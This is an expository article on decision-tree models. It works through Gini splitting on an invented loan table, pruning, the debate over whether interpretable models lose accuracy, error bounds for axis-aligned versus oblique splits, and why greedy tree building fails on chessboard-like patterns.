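# Accuracy and transparency in decision-tree models

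## How a decision tree classifies, and what transparency means

A decision tree is a model that assigns a case to a class by asking a series of short questions, each about one recorded feature of the case, such as whether an applicant's income is below 30,000 or whether the applicant is under 25. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked with such trees since the 1960s. Most tree building still follows the pattern set by CART (Leo Breiman and colleagues, 1984) and C4.5 (Ross Quinlan, 1993), the programs that made trees standard tools. Decision trees are appealing in lending or medicine because anyone can trace a prediction back through the questions. It is still an open question whether a model that a person can read predicts less accurately than one that nobody can read, and on what kinds of data.

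Researchers have long disagreed about whether simple models such as decision trees are less accurate. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction, as Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). Rudin replies that accuracy and simplicity do not conflict for most data tables. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the matter as contentious. Much of the disagreement comes from people making different comparisons.

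### Building a tree by hand

Suppose a lender has records of eight past loan applicants (the figures are invented).

| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Age | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 45 | defaulted |
| B | 22 | 30 | defaulted |
| C | 26 | 44 | defaulted |
| D | 34 | 43 | repaid |
| E | 45 | 36 | repaid |
| F | 48 | 23 | defaulted |
| G | 52 | 58 | repaid |
| H | 60 | 27 | repaid |

To find a rule for the lender's next applicant, a tree-building program tries every question of the form "is this feature below this threshold?" and scores how well each one separates defaulters from repayers. With eight different incomes and eight different ages, each feature has seven gaps where a threshold could go, so there are fourteen candidate questions.

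CART scores splits by Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of the classes in a group. A group containing only defaulters has impurity 1 − 1² = 0. The whole table, half defaulters and half repayers, has impurity 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5, the worst possible value with two classes. A split's score is the average impurity of the two groups it makes, weighted by the number of cases in each. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg give this formula in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, and *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, has an equivalent one.

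For the question "income below 30", applicants A, B and C answer yes. All three defaulted, so their impurity is 0. Of the five who answer no, four repaid and one defaulted, so their impurity is 1 − (4/5)² − (1/5)² = 0.32. The weighted average impurity is 3/8 × 0 + 5/8 × 0.32 = 0.20.

Only F answers yes to "age below 25", which makes a pure group of one. The other seven are three defaulters and four repayers, so their impurity is 1 − (3/7)² − (4/7)² ≈ 0.49. The weighted average is 7/8 × 0.49 ≈ 0.43. Both questions produce one pure group, but the age question leaves seven of the eight people almost as mixed as before. The income question is the better split, and none of the other twelve candidates has a weighted average below 0.33.

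The program then repeats the procedure inside each group. The three low earners all defaulted, so that group needs no further split. Among the other five, "age below 25" separates F from the four repayers and brings the impurity to 0, while the best further question about income lowers it only to 0.27. The finished tree predicts default if income is below 30. Otherwise, it predicts default if age is below 25 and repayment if not.

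A tree's end points are called leaves, and each leaf predicts the majority class of the training cases that reach it. The tree's depth is the largest number of questions a case can go through before reaching a leaf. The loan tree has three leaves and a depth of two.

On a chart with income on the horizontal axis and age on the vertical axis, the income question is a vertical line at 30. The rectangle to its left is labeled "default". The age question is a horizontal line at 25 that runs only to the right of the income line, because it applies only to people with incomes of 30 or more. It divides the right side into a lower rectangle (default) and an upper one (repayment). With more than two features, the rectangles become higher-dimensional boxes, but their sides stay parallel to the axes, which is why a test of one feature against a threshold is called an axis-aligned split.

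An oblique split tests a weighted sum of several features, so its boundary can slant. Among the eight applicants, income in thousands plus age in years happens to be 71 or less for every defaulter and 77 or more for every repayer. The single question "is income plus age below 74?" can therefore replace two axis-aligned questions, but it is harder to explain to a customer.

The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the split that looks best at each step without looking ahead or revising earlier choices, so it can miss a better tree of the same size. Programs work this way because finding the smallest tree that fits the data is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as tables grow.

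### Overfitting, testing and pruning

The age question in the loan tree may be unreliable because it rests on F alone. Young people on good incomes may default more often, or F may have lost a job. A program that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure will turn such accidents into rules. The result is overfitting, which means the tree fits the training data, the cases used to build it, better than it fits new cases. Depth makes overfitting worse because, according to the scikit-learn documentation, each further level doubles the number of cases needed to fill the tree.

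Accuracy on the training data is therefore a poor guide. Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on cases not used to build the tree. When data are scarce, researchers estimate it by cross-validation. They divide the table at random into k equal parts, build a tree on all parts but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. Murthy and colleagues used five parts and repeated the procedure ten times with new random divisions, so each accuracy they report is based on fifty trees.

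The loan table is small enough to do this by hand, leaving out one applicant at a time and placing each threshold midway between neighbouring values. The two-question tree classified all eight applicants correctly in training but gets only five right when tested on the applicant left out, misjudging D, F and H. A tree that stops after the income question got seven right in training and gets six right in the test. Eight invented applicants prove nothing about lending, but the results follow the usual pattern, in which the larger tree does better than the smaller one on the training data and worse on new cases.

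Pruning removes branches from a grown tree. CART's method looks for the tree with the smallest value of R + α × (number of leaves), where R is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong and α is the penalty for each leaf. The full loan tree has no errors and three leaves, so its value is 3α. Without the age question, the tree has two leaves and one error in eight cases, so its value is 1/8 + 2α, which is lower than 3α once α exceeds 1/8. Once α exceeds 3/8, pruning also removes the income question, leaving a single leaf. To decide how far to prune, Murthy and colleagues held back a random tenth of the training data and compared trees of decreasing size on it.

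### Ensembles and opaque models

An ensemble combines the outputs of multiple trees. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, each grown on a random variation of the data. Boosting adds up the outputs of trees built one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors. Murthy and colleagues already pointed to the simplest form, a majority vote among several trees, and to evidence that such votes are more accurate than single trees. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, expects that moving to an ensemble will substantially improve performance but make the model less interpretable. Each tree in a forest may be readable, but nobody can hold five hundred of them in mind and work out their average.

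A model is opaque when a person cannot tell from reading it why it made a prediction. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin uses "black box" for both functions too complicated for any human to understand and functions that a company keeps secret. Only complexity matters for accuracy, since a secret three-line rule would become readable once published. A neural network is the standard example of a complicated function. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, notes that one prediction can take millions of multiplications.

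Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three levels of transparency, in which a person can understand the whole model at once, each of its parts, or the algorithm that trained it. The parts of a tree are usually easy to understand (Lipton's example is "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150"), but the whole can be harder to take in because the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of any one path through it. A tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves, although each applicant faces at most ten questions. A rejected applicant could therefore check the decision, but a regulator could not take in what the tree does in general. Lipton concludes that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Methods Overview* is stricter and would reserve "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and very sparse linear models,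 if for anything. A claim that trees are readable therefore needs to specify their size, and experiments are needed to find out what size people can manage.

### Readable models and added explanations

Another way to get an explanation is to keep the opaque model and explain it afterwards. These post-hoc methods often fit a second, simpler model that imitates the first, either everywhere or near one prediction. Many work with any model, so they don't restrict the choice of model or reduce accuracy. Fazelpour (2024) grants this point in *Disciplining Deliberation* but notes doubts about the methods' reliability.

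Rudin objected in 2018 that such an explanation cannot be fully faithful. If it matched the opaque model everywhere, the opaque model would be unnecessary. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user does not know which those are. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's predictions can misstate the reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that used race could predict much the same outcomes, but it would wrongly attribute the original's predictions to race, which the original never used.

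That argument is strong against imitations but weaker against other tools. Some post-hoc methods only report what the model itself outputs when one input changes, for instance that the same applicant with 5,000 more in income would have got the loan. *Methods Overview* correctly regards such reports as faithful. But each report covers only one change, so a person who has seen twenty still does not know what the model would output for the twenty-first, whereas reading a small tree would show them. In the strict sense, a model is transparent if a person can follow how it reaches a prediction by reading the model itself. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between models that are transparent by design and approximations added later.

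### The cost of transparency

The accuracy lost to transparency is the test accuracy of the best opaque model minus that of the best readable model on the same data. If a forest classifies 90 percent of new cases correctly and the best small tree 87 percent, the difference is three percentage points.

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) shows why the accuracy lost to transparency can be negative. It treats readability as a constraint that lets the program search only some of the available models, for example only trees up to a certain depth. The best model in this restricted set cannot beat the best model in the full set, because the full set contains it. But the program has to choose a model using a limited sample of data, and it rarely finds the best one in either set. The error of the model it picks is the sum of approximation error,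 which is the error of the best model in the set, and estimation error, which is the extra error from picking a different one. Estimation error tends to be larger in a richer set, which offers more ways to fit accidents in the sample. Suppose the full set has 10 percent approximation error and 5 percent estimation error, and the readable set has 12 and 2. The opaque model then errs in 15 percent of cases and the readable one in 14, so the accuracy lost to transparency is minus one percentage point.

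According to Fazelpour, there is a trade-off between accuracy and transparency only if none of the models whose error is within a small margin of the best is readable. This has to be checked for each problem.

Whether readable models seem less accurate also depends on which models are compared. Rudin asked in 2018 whether anyone would think it fair to compare CART, a program from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018 and conclude that readable models are less accurate. The later essay similarly objects that Breiman's B for prediction graded CART's trees, not the best trees that exist. The size allowed for the readable model matters just as much. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) therefore describes the tradeoff as a curve showing the best attainable accuracy at each level of interpretability, for one data set and one class of models, so a single figure for the accuracy lost is only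 one point on such a curve.

Rudin also objects to the definition itself. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set, while reading the results and then repairing the data brought significant improvements. A comparison on a fixed data set leaves out that gain, so it probably overstates the accuracy lost by using a transparent model wherever somebody would have read the model and acted on it. It is still the only comparison that researchers can repeat across hundreds of data sets.

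### Four sources of loss

When a readable tree is less accurate than another model, the shape of its splits can be the reason. If the true boundary slants, as in the income-plus-age rule, an axis-aligned tree can only approximate it with a staircase of rectangles, and the fewer leaves the tree has, the coarser the approximation.

The loss can come from the search. Greedy scoring rates each feature by its immediate effect, but some features are useful only after another split. In Marton's invented table of twenty ship passengers, splitting on fare at the top barely reduces the impurity, although among the four youngest passengers fare perfectly separates survivors from those who died. The greedy search happens to find this split, because age scores best at the top and fare is considered again one level down. A better search would remove this kind of loss and leave the tree as readable as before.

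Instability is harder to fix. Small changes in the data can produce quite a different tree. In the loan table, leaving out F removes the age question, and leaving out H moves the age threshold from 25 to 29.5. Averaging many trees reduces this instability, but the resulting ensemble is no longer readable.

Finally, individual features may mean little. Income alone is informative about a loan, but the brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling which digit somebody wrote. Rudin's 2018 claim that simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones applied to data with naturally meaningful features, and Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains for images. A tree that tests one pixel per question needs very many questions, and even a person who could follow them all would learn little from any of them.

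## A slanted line between two classes

The error caused by axis-aligned splits is easiest to calculate when the rest of the problem is simple. Suppose the cases are points spread evenly over a square, with two features x and y that each run from 0 to 1. A point's class is "above" if y exceeds x and "below" if not. The labels contain no mistakes, and the supply of training points is unlimited. A single oblique split, "is y greater than x?", classifies every point correctly, so any errors the best axis-aligned tree makes come from the shape of its splits.

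### Counting the leaves

A tree with one question can split the square vertically at x = t. Most points to the left of the split are above the diagonal, so the left leaf predicts "above" and misclassifies the triangle under the diagonal, which has area t²/2. The right leaf predicts "below" and misclassifies a triangle of area (1 − t)²/2. The sum is smallest at t = 1/2, where it is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. A horizontal split gives the same result by symmetry, so the best tree with one question has an error of 25 percent.

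A larger tree can cut the square into k vertical strips, each 1/k wide, and then cut each strip once horizontally. The diagonal rises by 1/k within each strip. If the horizontal cut is at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip, the misclassified points form two triangles, one on each side of the middle. Each is 1/(2k) wide and 1/(2k) high, so its area is 1/(8k²). There are 2k triangles, so the total error is 2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k). An error of 1 percent requires 25 strips and 50 leaves, and an error of 0.1 percent requires 250 strips and 500 leaves.

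No other arrangement of the same number of rectangles does better. Suppose the diagonal covers a horizontal distance w inside some leaf. That leaf then contains the whole square of side w around that piece of the diagonal. Half of the square belongs to each class, so the leaf misclassifies an area of at least w²/2 whichever class it predicts. The distances for all L leaves add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each distance is 1/L. The total error is therefore at least L × 1/(2L²) = 1/(2L), which the strips achieve with their 2k leaves.

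A better search can't help much here either. With unlimited data, a greedy program guided by Gini impurity first splits at x = 0.5, then cuts the left half at a height of about 0.32, although 0.25 would be best. Its four-leaf tree has an error of 13.4 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for the best possible tree of that size.

In two dimensions, adding depth reduces the error with little extra computation. A tree of depth six can hold 50 leaves and a tree of depth nine can hold 500, and the three extra questions per case reduce the error tenfold. But the tree becomes harder to read, since a reader of 50 leaves has to work out from a long list of thresholds that they all approximate the rule "y is greater than x".

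### More features

With a third feature, z, the class can depend on whether z exceeds the average of x and y. The strips become k² square columns, and each column again gets one horizontal cut, at the boundary's height in the column's centre. Elsewhere in the column, the boundary differs from the cut by the average of the x and y offsets from the centre, each spread evenly between −1/(2k) and 1/(2k). The mean absolute difference is 1/(6k), which is also the tree's error. An error of 1 percent now requires 17 intervals each for x and y, and 2 × 17² = 578 leaves. An error of 0.1 percent requires 167 intervals each and 55,778 leaves, almost a hundred times as many.

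With d features there are k^(d−1) columns and the error is still proportional to 1/k, so the number of leaves is proportional to (1/error)^(d−1). The lower bound also holds, with different constants. If the boundary slants in all d directions, a box containing a piece of it with area A misclassifies a volume at least proportional to A^(d/(d−1)). Dividing a fixed boundary among L boxes therefore leaves an error at least proportional to L^(−1/(d−1)), however the tree arranges them. Here d counts only the features that the boundary depends on. If there are a hundred features but the class depends only on whether the second exceeds the first, 50 leaves are still enough for an error of 1 percent.

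The same count applies to curved boundaries. Nowak and Castro (2004), in *Classification Trees*, worked it out for a square divided into k² small squares. An ordinary curve crosses only about k of them, so pruning the splits elsewhere leaves a tree with a number of leaves proportional to k and an error of order 1/k. Scott and Nowak (2004), in *Minimax-Optimal Classification with Dyadic Decision Trees*, extended this to d dimensions for trees that always split a box in half. They also proved that if the boundary may be any surface of this kind, no method can guarantee an error that falls faster than n^(−1/d) as the number of training cases n grows, and that their trees come within a logarithmic factor of that rate. Axis-aligned trees are therefore a good choice when the form of the boundary is unknown, but they need about as many leaves for a flat boundary as for a wavy one.

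### Why each leaf needs data

Murthy and colleagues made a test set of 2,000 points with ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A point's class depends on whether its first five features add up to less than the other five, so the boundary between the classes is flat. They ran only oblique programs on it, and the best classified 99.7 percent of new points correctly with trees that averaged 2.2 leaves.

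A rough calculation, which treats sums of features as normally distributed and assumes that every leaf is assigned the right class, gives an error of about 39 percent for an axis-aligned tree with the best single question. A tree that cuts every feature in half has a depth of ten and 1,024 leaves, and its error is about 18 percent. Most of that error comes from the quarter of the points that have as many high values among the first five features as among the other five, where the tree's prediction is no better than chance. Cutting every feature into four takes a depth of twenty and about a million leaves, and the error is still about 9 percent. More efficient trees could use somewhat fewer leaves, but by the lower bound even the best trees eventually need about 2⁹ = 512 times as many leaves for each halving of the error.

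The training data limits how many questions are useful, even though a computer could handle twenty or even fifty. If 2,000 points are spread over 1,024 leaves, each leaf has about two, and with a million leaves nearly all are empty. An empty leaf has no majority class to predict, and the majority class in a leaf with very few points may be wrong, especially if there is label noise, meaning variation in the outcome that the recorded features cannot predict. If 10 percent of labels are wrong at random, a leaf well away from the boundary predicts the wrong class 10 percent of the time with one training point and 2.8 percent of the time with three.

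For trees that predict a number, Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, proved how these two errors combine. They studied optimal trees, which have the best score on the training data among all trees within a size limit. Up to constant factors, and with high probability, the squared error of an optimal tree with L leaves exceeds the unavoidable minimum by no more than

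(error of the best possible tree with L leaves) + L × log(nd)/n.

The theorem assumes that the true values are bounded and that extreme noise is rare, but it needs no assumption about how the features are distributed. The second term grows in proportion to the number of leaves. It would be proportional to L/n if the right splits were already known, and the logarithm appears because they have to be found from the data. More data shrinks only the second term. On the two-dimensional diagonal, a tree with ten leaves has an error of at least 1/(2 × 10), or 5 percent, even with unlimited data.

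In two dimensions, a few hundred leaves bring the error close to zero, and a few thousand cases are enough to fill them. But in ten dimensions, a fine enough staircase needs far more leaves than the available cases can fill.

### An experiment with slanted boundaries

The calculation so far leaves out correlated features and, for the most part, wrong labels. Setzu and Ruggieri (2023), in *Correlation and Unintended Biases on Univariate and Multivariate Decision Trees*, varied both in artificial data. Each dataset had 1,000 points and two normally distributed features. Across datasets, the correlation between the features ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the boundary between the classes was a straight line through the centre at 0, 15, 30 or 45 degrees to the horizontal axis. The researchers flipped none, 10 percent or 25 percent of the labels at random. They trained on 900 points, tested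 on the other 100, and limited the trees to a depth of either 1 or 16.

One study compared CART with a tree that could also use oblique splits. At each step, the program fitted six oblique splits by different methods, added CART's best single-feature split to the candidates, and kept the one with the lowest Gini impurity. The oblique tree could therefore use the same split as CART wherever that split scored best.

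At depth 1 with correct labels, the single-feature and oblique trees did equally well on the horizontal boundary, and the oblique tree did much better at 45 degrees. The expected size of this gap follows from geometry. The best single-feature split is a horizontal line through the centre, which misclassifies the points between that line and the true boundary. If r is the correlation between the vertical feature and the quantity whose sign determines the class, the share of misclassified points is arccos(r)/180°. The best single-feature split therefore has the following errors, while the right oblique split has none.

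| Angle of the boundary | Features uncorrelated | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 8.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 30° | 16.7% | 19.5% | 15.4% |
| 45° | 25.0% | 33.3% | 42.8% |

At 45 degrees, the error rises with the correlation, as Setzu and Ruggieri found. Positively correlated points cluster around the diagonal, which is also the boundary at that angle, so more of them fall into the misclassified wedges. At 15 degrees, the same clustering moves points away from the boundary, so a high correlation makes the single-feature split more accurate. Setzu and Ruggieri conclude that, for an oblique boundary without noise, a larger correlation means a larger gap. That is too general, because the effect depends on whether the points cluster along the boundary or away from it.

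Flipped labels narrowed the gap at depth 1. Some of this narrowing occurs because the test labels contain flips too, so a point on the wrong side of a split counts as correct whenever its label happens to be flipped. A true gap of 25 percentage points becomes 20 points with 10 percent of labels flipped, and 12.5 points with 25 percent flipped. Setzu and Ruggieri suggest that noise makes the boundary more complex until neither kind of split is adequate, but random flips do not change where the best boundary lies.

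At depth 16 with correct labels, CART could build a staircase, and the gap was smaller. Setzu and Ruggieri still report statistically significant differences in favour of the oblique tree, with values of −0.136, −0.159 and −0.270 at 15, 30 and 45 degrees, but they do not define these values. The values can't be differences in accuracy, because at 15 degrees a single question already gets the error down to 8.6 percent or less at any correlation, so a deep tree trained on correct labels should not lose 13.6 percentage points. The column is headed "Test outcome", for a paired t-test, but the values can't be t statistics either, because a t statistic of −0.27 would have a p-value of about 0.8 and the reported p-value is around 10⁻⁶⁸. The negative sign supports their claim that oblique trees did better, but the size of CART's loss at depth 16 remains unknown.

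With 10 percent of labels flipped, the order reversed at depth 16, and CART did better than the oblique tree. The oblique tree's results also became unstable, most strikingly for the horizontal boundary, where one ordinary split is enough. With 25 percent flipped, CART was still ahead, but by a smaller margin. Setzu and Ruggieri attribute this to overfitting by unnecessarily complex oblique splits. That is plausible, since the split that best isolates a few flipped points can be a slanted line unrelated to the real boundary. They did not prune their trees, though, so the result is a good reason not to grow deep oblique trees on noisy data without pruning. It is weaker evidence against using oblique splits on noisy data at all, since a single oblique split was the right answer for most of these datasets. CART's staircase also made its trees larger, with up to 50 percent more nodes (questions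 and leaves together) at every noise level.

### How fast the error falls with more data

Most of the exact theory concerns regression, where a tree predicts a number by averaging the training outcomes in each leaf. Error is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. In *Statistical Advantages of Oblique Randomized Decision Trees and Forests*, O'Reilly (2024) studied functions of many features that vary only along a few slanted directions, such as a risk that depends on ten measurements only through one weighted sum.

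The trees in O'Reilly's proofs are Mondrian trees, which choose both the feature and the position of each split at random, without looking at the outcomes. This makes them easier to analyze mathematically. An oblique Mondrian tree first replaces the original features with weighted sums of them and then splits on those sums. If the function has no sudden jumps and depends on s directions in the d-dimensional feature space, the squared error of an oblique Mondrian tree or forest falls at the rate n^(−2/(s+2)), provided the error in the directions of the weighted sums shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(s+2)). If that error shrinks more slowly, the rate is still better than the one for a general function of d features, but by less.

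O'Reilly proved a lower bound on the error of axis-aligned Mondrian trees, assuming that the features are spread evenly over the unit cube and that the outcome is a weighted sum of all d of them, plus noise. The reasoning resembles the staircase argument. If the leaves are boxes of width h, treating the sloping function as flat within each box causes a squared error of order h². Filling the cube takes about h^(−d) boxes, and each adds an error of order 1/n because its average is estimated from limited data. The total, h² + h^(−d)/n, is smallest when h is of order n^(−1/(d+2)), which makes the total of order n^(−2/(d+2)). Splitting more often on some features than on others does not improve this rate. The exponent contains d, rather than the d − 1 of the classification staircase, because a sloping function causes errors in every box, while a class boundary causes errors only in the boxes it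 crosses.

With ten features and one slanted direction, the oblique rate is n^(−2/3) and the axis-aligned rate is n^(−1/6). Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data at the oblique rate and 64 times as much at the axis-aligned rate.

Unlike the methods behind these trees, a practical program uses the outcomes to choose its splits and has to find the slanted directions itself. O'Reilly assumes that another method has already found the directions, and the lower bound applies only to single trees. In *Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries*, Cattaneo (2022) studied oblique trees that choose each split by minimising squared error, as CART does. He proved that, under suitable conditions, they predict about as accurately as neural networks when the true function is a sum of functions of slanted directions. *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits*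 (2025) adds convergence rates for trees whose splits each combine only a limited number of features. A person would also find such splits easier to read.

Axis-aligned trees can learn slowly even when their splits are not random. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) proved this for additive functions, a closely related kind of function, in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*. An additive function is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, so a plain weighted sum is a special case. If s of the features matter, the squared error of an axis-aligned tree cannot fall faster than n^(−2/(s+2)), even if somebody who knows the true function chooses all the splits. The bound requires the tree to be "honest", meaning that it uses one sample to choose the splits and another to calculate the averages in the leaves.

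Greedy search therefore does not cause the loss, which Tan and colleagues trace to each leaf averaging only its own cases. If a feature raises the outcome by the same amount everywhere, every case in the table is evidence about that amount, but a tree has to estimate it separately in each part of the space. Methods designed for additive functions pool the evidence and can reach an error of about s/n^(2/3) when n is large. Oblique splits would solve the problem for a weighted sum, but not in general for a sum of curves. Fitting one curve per feature solves it for a sum of curves and also produces a model that a person can read.

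Their simulations used 50 features, of which 10 or 20 mattered, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The predicted exponents are 2/12 ≈ 0.17 and 2/22 ≈ 0.09, and the exponents measured for honest CART trees were close to both. Ordinary CART trees, which use the same data for splits and averages, had somewhat larger errors that fell at a similar rate. Errors fell noticeably faster for random forests, because averaging many trees smooths the steps. They still fell more slowly than with the best methods for additive functions.

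This lower bound has explicit constants as well as a rate, so it can be calculated for specific cases. The paper's simplest simulated function is the sum of s features spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a noise variance of 0.01. If ten features matter and there are 1,000 training cases, every honest axis-aligned tree leaves at least 18 percent of the function's variance unexplained. With a million cases, it still leaves at least 5.6 percent. If only two features matter, the bound for 1,000 cases is about 0.5 percent.

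These numbers do not carry over to real data on loans or patients. The worst figures come from functions in which many features matter equally, and Tan and colleagues found that their bounds shrink when a few features have most of the influence. Features in real data also tend to be correlated. Scott and Nowak proved that if the points lie on a surface of lower dimension, the rate depends on the dimension of the surface instead of the number of features, and that their trees adapt to this dimension without needing it as an input.

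Squared error is also a poor measure of how many cases a tree puts in the wrong class. If an applicant has a 90 percent chance of repaying and a tree estimates it at 70 percent, the squared error is considerable, but the tree still predicts repayment. Only applicants whose chances are close to 50 percent are likely to end up in the wrong class, and their number varies from table to table.

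## A chessboard pattern that greedy tree building misses

A better search barely helps with a slanted line, but for some patterns the search causes all of the lost accuracy. Suppose that points again lie evenly over a square, with features x and y running from 0 to 1, and call a feature high if it exceeds 0.5. A point's class is "odd" if exactly one of its features is high and "even" otherwise, so the classes form a two-by-two chessboard. A tree that splits on whether x is high, and then splits both sides on whether y is high, has one leaf for each of the four squares and classifies every point correctly.

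A greedy program does not favor starting that way. After a split at x = 0.5, each half still contains as many odd points as even ones, so its Gini impurity is still 0.5. A split at y = 0.5 or any other threshold gives the same result, because every vertical or horizontal strip across the whole board is half odd and half even. All possible first splits therefore tie, including the two correct ones.

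In a finite sample, chance decides which of the tied splits scores best. Mazumder and Wang (2023), in *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition*, point out that CART's first split then fits only noise and is likely to fall near an edge of the square. A threshold near an edge leaves few points on one side, and moving it past one point changes a small group much more than a large one. Thresholds near the edge therefore offer more separate chances of a high score by luck.

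With only two features, the program can still recover from a poor first split. Suppose chance puts that split at x = 0.25. The part to the right has twice as many points above x = 0.5 as below it, so a split at y = 0.5 lowers its impurity from 0.5 to 0.44, and splits at x = 0.5 then separate the classes completely. The left part needs one more split. The finished tree is perfect, but it has six leaves instead of four and a depth of three instead of two.

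### Adding irrelevant features

Recovery becomes unlikely when most features are irrelevant. Suppose a table has 100 yes/no features, and the class depends on whether exactly one of two particular features is "yes". A split on any of the other 98 leaves the chessboard pattern unchanged, and until the tree has used one of the two relevant features, neither looks better than the rest, so the program picks features more or less at random. With about 1,000 training cases, it can make roughly ten splits in a row before it runs out of cases. Ten random picks from 100 include at least one of the two relevant features with a probability of 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19 percent. For the other 81 percent of new cases, the tree's predictions are no better than chance, so its overall accuracy stays below 60 percent. Raising that probability to 50 percent would take 29 splits in a row and about 2²⁹,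 or 540 million, training cases.

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) proves a general version of this for yes/no features that are independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no". On patterns like the chessboard, the error of a greedy tree stays above a fixed level unless the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of features, even if the labels contain no noise. The error of an optimal tree is at most proportional to 2^s × log(d)/n, where s of the d features matter and n is the number of cases. The limit on greedy trees also applies to random forests, which average many of them.

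They also worked out which patterns greedy programs can learn. If each feature is written as +1 or −1, a pattern can be written as a sum of products of features, each with a coefficient. Greedy building works for almost all values of the coefficients if the products can be ordered so that each one introduces at most one new feature. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets this condition because its first two products introduce x₁ and x₂, and the third adds only x₃. The chessboard pattern fails it because its only product, x₁x₂, introduces two features at once.

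Exact chessboards are probably rare in real tables, but patterns close to a chessboard are also hard for greedy programs. If the first term of that function is αx₁ with a small α, the number of cases a greedy program needs grows at least as fast as 1/α², up to the exponential limit. Making the effect ten times weaker therefore raises the minimum a hundredfold, within that limit.

### When greedy building provably works

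The best-known guarantee for CART assumes a condition called sufficient impurity decrease. The condition holds if, for some fixed λ > 0, every box the tree might create has a single split that removes at least a fraction λ of the true function's remaining variance. For two classes coded as 0 and 1, the variance is half the Gini impurity. On the full chessboard, the variance is 1/4 and no split reduces it, so λ would have to be zero and the condition fails.

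The guarantee follows from repeated multiplication. If every level of the tree removes at least a fraction λ, at most (1 − λ)^h of the variance remains after h levels. Mazumder and Wang proved that the squared error of a CART tree of depth h is, up to constants and with high probability, no more than about

(1 − λ)^h + 2^h × h × log(nd)/n.

As in the bound for optimal trees, the second term grows with the number of leaves, which here can reach 2^h. For a straight line in one feature, splitting an interval in the middle leaves a quarter of the variance, so λ is 3/4. At the best depth, the error then falls as n^(−2/3), ignoring logarithms. But a greedy program can satisfy the condition and still have a very weak guarantee. If λ is only 0.1, the guaranteed rate is about n^(−0.13), and halving the bound takes about 190 times as much data, compared with 2.8 times when λ is 3/4.

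Mazumder and Wang also showed that many sums of one-feature curves satisfy the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART* (2026) lists other assumptions under which CART's error goes to zero. For classification, Kearns and Mansour's 1996 guarantee assumes that the available splits are already slightly correlated with the class, as Balcan and Sharma (2025) explain in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Trees*. The chessboard doesn't satisfy this assumption either.

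Oblique splits would let the greedy program find a useful first split. The question "is x + y below 0.5?" cuts off a corner that contains only even points and lowers the average impurity from 0.5 to 0.43. *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits* uses this kind of pattern to show that the impurity condition covers more functions once splits can combine features, and Murthy and colleagues tested their oblique program on a rotated chessboard. But the four-leaf tree is already perfect and easy to read, so a better search is the more natural remedy.

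### How programs find optimal trees

Most fast programs for optimal trees first turn every feature into yes/no questions. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the best known, GOSDT. It puts a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values. This loses no possible split, but it turns a column with 1,000 different incomes into 999 questions. With k questions and a depth of h, a search may have to examine up to about (2k)^h groups of cases. At a depth of four, that is 2.6 million groups with 20 questions and 16 trillion with 999.

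Many researchers therefore keep only some thresholds, such as those that divide a column into ten equal parts. "Optimal" then means the best tree that uses the remaining questions. Even dropping only the thresholds between neighbouring cases of the same class, as some programs do, can reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues constructed a two-feature dataset on which this lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 percent.

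GOSDT and CART's pruning both minimise the share of training cases misclassified plus a penalty for each leaf (λ now stands for that penalty). But GOSDT considers all trees, not only pruned versions of one greedy tree. On the chessboard, the sum is 0.5 + λ for a single leaf and 4λ for the perfect tree, so the perfect tree has the lower sum whenever λ is below 1/6. CART's pruning can't find that tree if the greedy stage never built it.

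The penalty also lets the program skip most trees, through a method called branch and bound. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the program has found the perfect tree, whose score (error plus penalty) is 0.20. It then considers trees that split at x = 0.5 and make the left half a leaf. That leaf misclassifies a quarter of all points, and each tree has at least two leaves, so the score is at least 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 however the right half is completed. The program can discard all these trees without building them. It can also skip every tree with five or more leaves, since the penalty alone would be at least 0.25.

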